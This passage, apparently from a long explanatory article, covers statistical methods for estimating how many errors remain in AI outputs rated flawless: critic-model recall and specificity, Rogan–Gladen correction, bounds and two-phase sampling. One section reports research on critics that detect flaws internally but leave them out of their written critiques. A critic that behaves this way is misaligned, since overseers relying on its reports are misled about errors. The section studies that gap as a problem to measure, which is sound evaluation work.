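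A developer can restore the bound by replacing v with a corrected precision, which requires only an upper limit on a. The lowest possible precision is (v − a)/(1 − a), which assumes that checkers never dismiss a real error. In the example, this is 0.14/0.9, or about 15.6%, so θ is at least 7.8%. The true value is 9.75%.

### Repeated readings and the CrossAudit study

The critic usually misses enough errors that the bound is valid but loose. One reason is that the audit may sample only one critique per output. McAleese and colleagues did this, and a second critique might have identified a problem that the first left out.

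*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) shows how much a single reading can miss. It tested CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model reviews work by another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems, and 1,020 of the programs passed the tests visible to the model. A larger hidden set of tests showed that 110 of these (10.8%) were defective. These defects resemble errors in flawless-rated data more closely than planted bugs do, because a model made them and they had already passed one check.

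The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the task, the visible tests and the program, and graded each problem it found as blocking or advisory. A program counted as flagged if the reviewer reported a blocking problem in at least one reading. Dong measured false flags using 150 of the correct programs. The last column below shows the share of all 1,020 programs that perfect checkers would confirm as faulty if every flag on a defective program named its real defect.

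| Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Largest possible confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Eight | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Twenty, pooled over three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% | 5.2% |

(The 4.5% is inferred from other figures in the paper.) With one reading, the audit's minimum would have been about a ninth of the true rate of 10.8%. With twenty, it would have been about half. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so recall had not levelled off, and the measurements don't show where it would. The 30.0% has a 95% interval from 20.0% to 40.7%.

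Repetition helps only if the readings differ. Claude Haiku 4.5, run with its random variation turned off, gained 1.8 points of recall between its first and eighth readings. Litvak ran general-purpose models on the psychology papers three times each and found no additional errors. Changing the instructions can do more than repetition. When Dong told GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover, eight readings flagged 60.9% of the defective programs, but also 36.7% of the correct ones.

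These extra false flags make the bound easier to break, even as they move it closer to the true value. If checkers confirm 90% of real errors, the bound from eight ordinary readings holds until they also confirm about 55% of false flags. With the twenty pooled readings, that limit falls to about 19%. In Google DeepMind's experiment, crowd workers who saw a wrong verdict erred about 55% of the time, and an error rate that high would break the second bound.

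Dong, an independent researcher working alone, directed an AI agent that designed, ran and wrote up the experiments, and no person rated anything. Hidden tests determined which programs were defective, so the recall figures do not depend on a model's opinion, but the tests may be too strict. Of the 110 defective programs, 57 were never flagged by any of three model families. Two models judged that in 44 of these 57 cases the task description did not make clear what the program should return, so some of these programs may be reasonable answers to vague tasks.

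Another of Dong's experiments tested the reviewer on scientific results, including 74 items built to have no defects. The reviewer flagged 12 of them. Reading each flag showed that eight identified real defects, such as a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. The other four rested on wrong calculations or a nonexistent syntax error. Counting all 12 as false would have been the same mistake as treating every flawless-rated output as correct, and would have tripled the apparent number of false flags.

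### Caution, scattered errors and omissions

The critic misses some errors because it has learned not to report certain types. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without the search step was cautious in general and also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Misattributed quotations and wrong drug doses would have been rarer in its training than any type of bug, so the critic may well have missed many of them.

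A model may also report a problem but grade it too low to count. In Dong's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised blocking problems in only 4 of the 110 defective programs, but it raised some kind of problem in 59.1% of them and in 34.0% of the correct programs. Sonnet looked much worse than GPT-5.6 Terra when only blocking problems were counted, and much better when all problems were. A developer who drops the mild complaints to save checkers' time gets a lower flag rate and probably a higher unflagged error rate.

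The format of a critique also affects which errors it catches. CriticGPT quotes a passage and comments on it, which suits an error in one place. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that a real bug may be spread over many lines and that they had not investigated such cases. Dong's reviewer missed similar faults. It read data tables of 120 rows, some with planted faults, and flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with one column's values shuffled. These faults appear only when the reader compares many rows. A chatbot answer whose last paragraph contradicts its first presents a milder version of the same problem.

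Omissions leave nothing to quote. Litvak's first set of planted errors in psychology papers was too easy to separate the models, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of the final 100 errors, and two commercial reviewing tools caught only two more. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the disclosures about preregistration (a public plan filed before a study begins) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but none of the systems did.

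Omissions count as errors in flawless-rated data when the top rating also requires completeness, as it does in NVIDIA's rating guide. By that standard, an answer about two medicines that omits a dangerous interaction is wrong, even if every sentence in it is true.

Critics can find omissions when they have something to compare the output with. Most of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues collected from their 2022 models were claims that a summary had left something out, and those models had access to the original text. A critic given only a question and an answer has to work out what a complete answer would contain.

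In the psychology study, a language model decided whether each system's comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions. The study also did not measure false positives. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 errors, but nobody checked how many of its other comments were right.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

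A critic may also detect an error, in some sense, but leave it out of its written critique. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers to the same question and picked the better one by two methods. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the problems were. If the first method picks better answers, a difference called the critique gap, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

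The gap depended on the task. The model's own judgment did better on summaries and on a logic puzzle in which the answer must satisfy a list of clauses, while the critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. In its announcement, OpenAI interpreted this as models knowing about problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

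The gap for summaries might have a less interesting cause. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a model could recognize a writer's style and guess that the writer's summaries tend to have flaws, without noticing any in the summary it is scoring. A score based on that guess would help predict errors, but there would be no hidden critique to extract.

McAleese and colleagues tried to measure the gap for CriticGPT by training separate models to judge whether a person had tampered with a piece of code. They hoped to learn how much a model could detect without explaining it. But in the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The yes-or-no judgment therefore did not set an upper limit on what a critic could find, and the team left the question for later work. This also means that a developer cannot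 safely estimate the unflagged error rate m by asking a model to score the unflagged outputs.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five small model setups multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Given a corrupted problem and a clean one, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity picked out the corrupted one more than 98% of the time. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, and answers at both were wrong about equally often, so it gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

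The same classifier was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong, so detecting a corrupted step is not the same as understanding its consequences. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of them was acting as a critic. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related behaviour in reasoning models, which sometimes recover from a mistake planted in their working and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. This is harmless when the goal is a correct answer, but a critic that did the same would fail to report the error.

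### Errors that models share

A critic is least likely to flag an error that it would make itself. OpenAI trained CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT it was compared with from the same pretrained model. If ChatGPT gave a wrong date because its pretraining data contained the wrong date, CriticGPT had probably learned it too. The audited answers may have come from other versions of ChatGPT, so CriticGPT could share fewer of their errors.

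Using a different company's model as the critic helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and size. Better critics may therefore share a larger proportion of the errors they still miss.

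Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had also labelled. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Five would have been worth nearly 2, and under this formula no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If a panel like this acted as critics, its unanimous approval would leave those errors in the unflagged group.

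The judges in that panel are one or two generations old, but newer models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with language models that reason before they answer. When Jev was confident but disagreed with human labels, the language models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, repeated its verdict 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have given about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. Some of this agreement may come from a difference in convention between models and people, since the models rated work more harshly than people did on most panels with graded scales.

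The studies of planted and hidden errors look more encouraging, because pooling raised recall from 71% to 93% in Litvak's study and from 30% to 48% in Dong's. The two sets of findings are compatible. Models differ enough that a second one finds some errors the first missed, but the errors left after pooling are disproportionately the ones that are hard for every model, and adding more models will not remove them.

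Critics can also miss the same errors as the raters whose work they check. Saunders and colleagues thought their critic, which imitated labelers, was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. The contractors whose rankings trained CriticGPT came from the pool that worked on ChatGPT. If an error looks right to that whole pool, nobody rewards the critic for catching it. Planted bugs partly solve this problem, because the contractor who plants a bug knows about it even if they would have missed it in someone else's code.

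## Correcting the flag rate with measured recall and specificity

If a developer knew exactly what share of errors the critic catches and what share of correct outputs it wrongly flags, they could calculate the true error rate θ from the flag rate without checking any flags. Epidemiologists have corrected the results of imperfect medical tests this way since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula, and researchers now apply it to language models that judge other models' work. The calculation is simple, but measuring the critic's recall and specificity on outputs that raters have already passed is much harder.

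### From flag rate to error rate

The flag rate is the sum of the true flags, Se·θ, and the false flags, (1 − Sp)(1 − θ), each as a share of all outputs:

f = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Grouping the terms that contain θ gives f = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)θ. If the pool contains no errors, the flag rate equals the false-flag rate, 1 − Sp. It rises in a straight line as errors become more common and reaches Se when every output has one. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

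θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, f is 0.15, Se is 0.6 and Sp is 0.9. The numerator is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.5, so θ is 0.10, which matches the example's true error rate.

A developer measures Se and Sp by running the critic on a calibration set, which contains outputs that people have already sorted into faulty and correct. The share of errors in this set can differ from the share in the pool, because the developer calculates recall only from the faulty outputs and specificity only from the correct ones. This is why planted errors can be used for calibration. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated calibration sets whose accuracy differed from that of the test data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the alternatives they tried did not.

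The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's index, or J. A perfect critic has a J of 1. A critic that flags faulty and correct outputs equally often has a J of 0, so the formula has no solution. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J alongside any corrected figure, because halving J doubles the effect of a mistake in the other inputs. The paper also cites Greiner's 2003 result that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate.

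Running many critics and comparing their flags can't replace calibration. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without outside information on the critics' accuracy, θ could be anything from 0 to 1, however many models a developer uses and however often each one reads the outputs, because any pattern of flags could have come from critics whose flags are unrelated to errors. Assuming that critics flag faulty outputs at least as often as correct ones doesn't help, because they could still flag both equally often. Older methods infer raters' accuracy from their agreement, but they usually assume that raters err independently, and language models don't.

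If people do check the flags, the developer needs to know only the critic's recall. With accurate checkers, f·v is the share of outputs in which the critic found a real error, so θ = f·v / Se. In the example, θ is 0.06/0.6, which is again 10%. Bianchi and colleagues' results can be adjusted the same way, using the 60% recall they measured on planted mistakes.

### The margin of error

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labeled outputs. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. They estimate the share of answers that are correct, but the formula works the same way for errors. Let n be the number of outputs the critic reads, n₁ the number of faulty outputs in the calibration set and n₀ the number of correct ones. The variance of the estimate is approximately

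[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The three terms in the brackets come from chance variation in the flag rate, the measured specificity and the measured recall. Dividing by J² increases all three. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate, with slight adjustments for small samples, and is cut off at 0 and 1.

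Only the first term shrinks as the critic reads more outputs. A developer can cheaply have the critic read a million outputs, but this doesn't make the calibration set's estimates of recall and specificity more precise. The table applies the formula to the running example, where the estimate is 10%.

| Outputs the critic reads | Faulty outputs in calibration set | Correct outputs in calibration set | Margin, in percentage points |
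|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | ±11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | ±10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 170 | ±8.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 1,700 | ±2.8 |

With 200 calibration outputs split evenly between correct and flawed, the interval includes zero no matter how many outputs the critic reads. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because 90% of the pool is correct. The same 200 labels would therefore give a narrower interval if most of them went to correct outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each kind first and using the results to choose the split.

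Lee and colleagues give an example in which an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 calibration items. The judge has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and gives a positive verdict on 30% of the test items. This case is favorable because such a judge would give 30% positive verdicts even if the true rate were zero, so about half of the interval falls below zero and the method cuts it off. Even then, their formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative calibration items, and just under 0.1 with 200 of each, so the 200 may be a count per kind rather than a total.

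With that many human labels, a developer could also estimate θ by labeling a random sample, without using a critic. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this one for the same number of labels. For a critic that has equal recall and specificity and reads unlimited outputs, their condition implies that both must be at least about 93% if θ is 10%, and about 98% if θ is 2%. Few of the critics described so far are that accurate.

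### The correction in practice

The correction changes the flag rate little when missed errors and false flags nearly balance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Their tool found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them. Two security researchers labeled a sample of 200 of these skills by hand, without seeing the tool's results. The tool missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 safe ones, which gives a recall of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected rate is 26.5%, because missed vulnerable skills had lowered the raw rate by about 4.6 points and false flags had raised it by about 4.3.

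The team put the true rate between 23% and 30%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a slightly wider margin of about 5 points on either side. Almost all of the variance comes from the 200 labeled skills, and less than 2% comes from the 31,132 scanned skills.

The correction was larger in *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, where it lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from the model's 23.9% to 15.0%. The corrected share of educational posts was 19.5% using the study's final human labels, 12.7% using one annotator's labels, and 24.0% using the other's. Recall and specificity always measure agreement with some person's judgment, so the corrected rate depends on that person's severity threshold.

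When recall and specificity are measured on a small calibration set, the corrected error rate can fall below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend films, products and businesses, and used one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether each recommendation existed in the relevant catalog. For the film catalog, MovieLens, the judge flagged 0.6% to 2.7% of recommended titles as nonexistent, depending on the model. After correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

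Ravikumar attributes the negative estimates to the specificity figure, which rested on only three labeled titles. The paper treats a title that exists as the positive case, so its specificity corresponds to recall in an error audit. The false-flag rate may be another cause. The published counts suggest that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 labeled titles that did exist, a rate of 2.5%, and three of the four raw flag rates were lower than that. The estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the measured false-flag rate, so a single label can change the estimate's sign when errors are rare.

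*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, avoids this by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier step had marked as hits. About one report in a thousand contains a relevant case, so even a tiny false-flag rate would make a corrected count across all reports meaningless. Among the hits, the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher. A developer could do the same with a group of outputs in which errors are common, but the result would not cover errors outside that group.

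Low recall also makes the corrected rate sensitive to small differences in the assumed recall and specificity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check on a food-ordering chatbot with a full human review of the conversations. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and about 18% over the whole project. If such a check reports problems in 10% of conversations, the estimator gives a true rate between 29% and 56% for recall of 0.18 to 0.22 and specificity of 0.95 to 1. The researchers present this range only as an illustration, because they never measured specificity and their recall counts recurring problems rather than individual conversations.

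In another batch of 100 conversations, the check reported nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With f at zero, the formula gives zero or less for any values of recall and specificity, so it provides no estimate. The model behind the check had detected many such problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, but the developers had not connected its quality scores to the pass-or-fail verdict. Recall therefore depends on which part of a critic's output counts as a flag, and the developer needs to use the same rule for the calibration set and the pool.

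### Errors that have already escaped a person

The most serious objection to the method is that the recall figure may be too high for flawless-rated data. Developers usually measure recall on inserted errors or errors somebody has already detected. Errors in flawless-rated data have escaped at least one rater, and they may be harder for the critic to detect as well.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. The critic catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, for an overall recall of 60%. Raters catch 95 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, so 5 obvious and 80 subtle errors remain in the data rated flawless. The critic's recall on those 85 errors is only about 34%, because the raters have already removed most of the errors that the critic is good at finding.

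Recall could also be higher than the calibration suggests. A rater may miss a mistake about an obscure software library that a model trained on the library's documentation would catch. CriticGPT caught many planted bugs that contractors missed, although it probably shares some of their blind spots. Nobody seems to have published a critic's recall on errors in flawless-rated training data, so it is uncertain whether recall there is higher or lower than the calibration suggests, and by how much.

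Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive what happens when calibration does not carry over to the data of interest. Write Se and Sp for the values measured in calibration, and Se\* and Sp\* for the critic's real values on the pool. With plenty of data, the estimate settles at θ plus a bias of

[ θ(Se\* − Se) + (1 − θ)(Sp − Sp\*) ] / (Se + Sp − 1).

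The next table applies this to the running example. The true error rate is 10% in every row, and the developer always assumes a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The last column assumes that people check the flags without mistakes and that the developer divides the confirmed share by 0.6.

| Real recall | Real specificity | Flag rate | Rogan–Gladen estimate | Confirmed share divided by assumed recall |
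|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 19.5% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 16.5% | 13% | 5% |

If real recall is 0.3, the estimate is 4%, less than half the true rate. If real specificity is 0.85, the estimate is 19%, nearly double the true rate. A 5-point mistake in specificity biases the estimate more than a 30-point mistake in recall because specificity applies to the 90% of outputs that are correct. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) similarly find that when failures are rare, most of the bias in their own estimator comes from mistakes in the false-flag rate. In the last row, the two mistakes partly cancel, so the estimate of 13% is close to the true rate by luck.

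When people check the flags and remove the false ones, the developer doesn't need to assume how many there are. A wrong value for specificity therefore doesn't distort the estimate, but a wrong value for recall still does.

The confidence interval covers only chance variation, so it would not reflect any of these mistakes. A developer with a large calibration set of planted errors could report 4% with a narrow margin. Recall could be even lower than in the table. In Dong's study, a single reading by the reviewer flagged only 10.7% of the defective programs that had already passed visible tests. That was a different critic on a different task, but if the true recall were 10.7%, the estimate in the running example would be about 0.1%. If recall were lower than the false-flag rate of 10%, the estimate would be negative.

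### Evidence that a critic's accuracy does not carry over

Error rates can differ greatly even between groups of similar outputs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judge models that assessed whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In an error audit, each missed success would be a false flag, so the false-flag rate was several times higher for long runs than for short ones. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length may not be the cause.

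Fiedler found similar differences between the models under evaluation. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On math questions, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In one subject, using a single calibration for both models made the better model appear worse, with an interval that seemed to rule out a tie. A developer who calibrates a critic on one chatbot's answers and applies the result to its successor's answers risks the same error.

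Researchers often have to accept that risk. In their study of reviews of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues used a model to judge which pairs of criticisms made the same point, and corrected the match rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their calibration pairs all involved AI reviewers, but they also applied the correction to pairs from two human reviewers. They call the assumption that the judge's error rates carried over to those pairs "plausible but untested".

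### Calibrating on the same kind of output

One way to address this objection is to calibrate on flawless-rated outputs themselves. People would thoroughly check a random sample and compare the errors they find with the critic's flags. This removes most of the mismatch, as long as the checkers can find errors that the first rater missed, but it takes many checks because errors are rare. Finding 30 faulty outputs takes about 300 thorough checks if θ is 10%, and 1,500 if it is 2%.

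The random sample also estimates θ by itself, so the critic's only role is to make the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random sample to correct a model's average mistake, has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is mainly useful when the labeled outputs are not a random sample of the pool, which is also when its assumption is hardest to check.

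A larger calibration set does not correct for calibration data that differ from the target data. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction with 48 calibration items per experimental group and got an interval that included zero. According to the paper, more items would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the calibration data resemble the target data.

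For code, a developer can get suitable errors more easily by using hidden tests to find programs that passed the visible tests but are still wrong, as in Dong's study. These are natural errors that have survived a check, but they are not necessarily the ones a human rater would miss.

### Correcting by subgroup

A developer can also measure recall and specificity separately for different kinds of output, correct the flag rate within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its size. Lee and colleagues suggest separating short from long responses.

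Suppose that half of the flawless-rated outputs are short and half are long, and that the critic wrongly flags 5% of the correct short outputs and 20% of the correct long ones. In both groups, recall is 0.6 and the error rate θ is 10%, so the overall flag rate is 17.25%. If 90% of the correct outputs in the calibration set are short, the developer measures a false-flag rate of 6.5% and estimates θ at about 20%. Correcting each group separately, with its own false-flag rate, gives the true 10%.

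Measuring recall and specificity separately for each group of examples takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated agent runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five calibration labels of each outcome in a group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this standard covered only 21% of the runs to be evaluated. With 4,800, they covered 80%. For the other groups, the researchers recommend letting the success rate range from 0 to 1. In one example, a fifth of the runs fell into such groups, which put the overall success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Treating the long runs like the short ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

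Subgroups help only if the developer can observe what makes the critic more or less accurate. The developer can easily record length and subject, but not the subtlety of an error nobody has found yet. Grouping therefore would not correct the estimate in the earlier example, where raters had removed most of the obvious errors.

### Reporting a range

If no calibration set is close enough, a developer can put limits on the critic's accuracy and report every value of θ that fits them. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that if recall is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

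(f + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ f/a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The lower limit assumes that the critic flags every faulty output and makes as many false flags as b allows. The upper limit assumes that it makes no false flags and has the lowest recall allowed. They advise taking a and b from the cautious ends of confidence intervals, measured on data that the developer doesn't also use for the flag rate.

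With a flag rate of 15%, a recall of at least 0.3 and a specificity of at least 0.87, the true error rate θ lies between about 2% and 50%. If recall is also at most 0.8 and specificity at most 0.95, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a somewhat narrower range, from 3% (recall 0.8, specificity 0.87) to 40% (recall 0.3, specificity 0.95). The range is still wide, even though the critic has read the whole pool, because its accuracy is so uncertain.

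Checking the flags narrows the range considerably. If accurate checkers confirm errors in 6% of all outputs, the same limits on recall put θ between 7.5% (0.06/0.8) and 20% (0.06/0.3). Stoye set similar limits for COVID-19 tests, assuming that they detected between 70% and 95% of infections and never gave a false positive.

Stoye also explains why it is better to put limits on recall than on the share of negative results that are wrong, which in an audit is the unflagged error rate m. Setting a minimum for m partly assumes the answer, because it also sets a minimum for θ. If a developer assumes that at least 5% of unflagged outputs contain an error, then with a flag rate of 15% the estimate of θ can't fall below 4.25%, even if checkers reject every flag. Limits on recall still allow θ to be zero.

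Shen, Balashankar and colleagues keep the judge's recall and false-flag rate within intervals taken from a small set of human labels, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data. On tests with real data, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. They also show that if the assumed accuracy is fixed at the wrong value, the resulting bias stays the same size as the data grow, while the chance variation around it shrinks.

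## Checking unflagged outputs to estimate the total

Limits on the critic's recall leave a wide range for θ because nobody has checked the outputs the critic passed. If people also check a random sample of those outputs, the developer can estimate the unflagged error rate m directly, without relying on recall and specificity measured on planted errors or another dataset.

### Two-phase sampling

Statisticians call this design two-phase or double sampling. A cheap, fallible measurement covers every item, and an expensive, accurate one covers a sample. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, trace it to Tenenbein, who used it in 1970 to estimate a proportion and worked out the best sizes for the two samples given their costs. For an audit, it works as follows:

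1. The critic reads every flawless-rated output in the pool, and the developer records the flag rate f.
2. The developer draws one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the unflagged ones.
3. People check both samples against the same written severity threshold. In the flagged sample, they record any error they find, including errors that the critique doesn't mention.
4. The developer multiplies each sample's error rate by its group's share of the pool and adds the results, which gives θ = f·v + (1 − f)·m.

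In this example, the 24% is OpenAI's confirmation rate and the other inputs are invented.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the pool | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Outputs checked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Checked outputs with an error | 120 (24%) | 10 (2%) | 130 |
| Pool outputs that each checked output represents | 40 | 160 | |
| Estimated outputs with an error | 4,800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

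The estimate of θ is 4.8% + 1.6% = 6.4%. With n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged outputs checked, its variance is approximately

f²·v(1 − v)/n₁ + (1 − f)²·m(1 − m)/n₀,

which gives a 95% interval from about 5.2% to 7.6%. An audit of the flags alone would have stopped at 4.8% and missed a quarter of the errors.

The critic doesn't have to be accurate, because its verdicts only sort the outputs into two groups. Even a critic that flagged outputs at random would give an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one. In the example, the two-phase design checks 1,000 outputs and gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. Checking 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the whole pool would give a margin of about 1.5 points, and matching the two-phase design would take about 1,500 random checks.

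The same checks also measure the critic's performance on the data of interest. Its estimated recall is 4,800 out of 6,400, or 75%, and its specificity is about 84%. But the recall estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points because it is based on only ten errors found among the unflagged outputs.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The unflagged group contributes about 63% of the variance but only a quarter of the estimated errors. One more error in the unflagged sample would raise θ by 0.16 points, compared with 0.04 points for one more in the flagged sample.

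Each extra check therefore reduces the margin far more in the unflagged group. Reviewing all 19,500 remaining flagged outputs would reduce the margin from 1.2 points to about 1.0, and checking another 500 unflagged outputs would reduce it almost as much.

For a fixed number of checks, the ideal split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here that means checking about 430 flagged and 570 unflagged outputs, which is barely better than an even split. An even split can be much worse than the ideal when there are many groups of very different sizes. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.6 points when each group got the same number of checks, 2.5 when larger groups got more,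 and 2.4 with Neyman allocation.

Developers can also use early results to decide which outputs to check next, but the gains seem small. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) tested this for algorithms that search electronic health records for a disease. When the algorithm's risk score strongly indicated where the missed cases were, steering reviewers toward them reduced the error of the estimates by about 4%. On real records of breast cancer patients, it didn't reliably help.

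Those records show how imprecise an estimate from a small unflagged sample can be. The algorithm was supposed to find patients whose cancer had returned within three years. Among 2,503 patients, it found 68 of the 108 recurrences. The other 40 were among the 2,367 patients it didn't flag, so a sample of 125 unflagged charts would contain about two missed recurrences on average. Tang and colleagues knew every patient's true status, so they could repeat the sampling 500 times and compare each estimate with the algorithm's actual recall. That recall was 63%, but the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 45% to 87%.

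If the sample contains no errors, the usual variance formula gives zero for the unflagged group, as though m were known exactly. But if 1% of the unflagged outputs were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so m could still be about 1%. With 80,000 unflagged outputs, that is 800 errors, or 0.8 points of θ. Tang and colleagues give an exact limit for this case, based on the largest number of missed cases that could plausibly exist when the sample contains none. Their limit is two-sided and therefore a little more cautious, and it comes to about 980 errors here.

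### Verification bias

Simply combining the two samples gives misleading estimates. In the example, people found errors in 130 of the 1,000 outputs they checked, but this 13% rate is twice the correct estimate because half of the checked outputs came from the flagged fifth of the pool. Combining the samples also makes the critic appear to have a recall of 92% (120 of 130) and a specificity of only 56% (490 of 870).

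Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors more often order the definitive test for patients who tested positive on a cheaper one, and researchers then calculate the cheaper test's accuracy from the verified patients alone. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that calculates the disease rate among verified patients separately for positive and negative results on the cheaper test, then applies each rate to all patients with that result.

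*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses a dataset of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them also had angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Among those 471, 42% had the disease, and the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. The disease was present in 46% of the verified patients with a positive scan and 11% of those with a negative one. About 53% of all 2,688 scans were positive, and weighting the two rates accordingly gives a disease rate of about 30%, a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 59%.

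The correction is right only if the scan result alone determined who went on to angiography. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if doctors also considered other information about a patient, even the disease rates among positive and negative results can be wrong. Auditors would make the same mistake if they checked only the unflagged outputs that users had complained about, which probably contain more errors than the rest. Choosing outputs at random within the flagged and unflagged groups avoids the problem.

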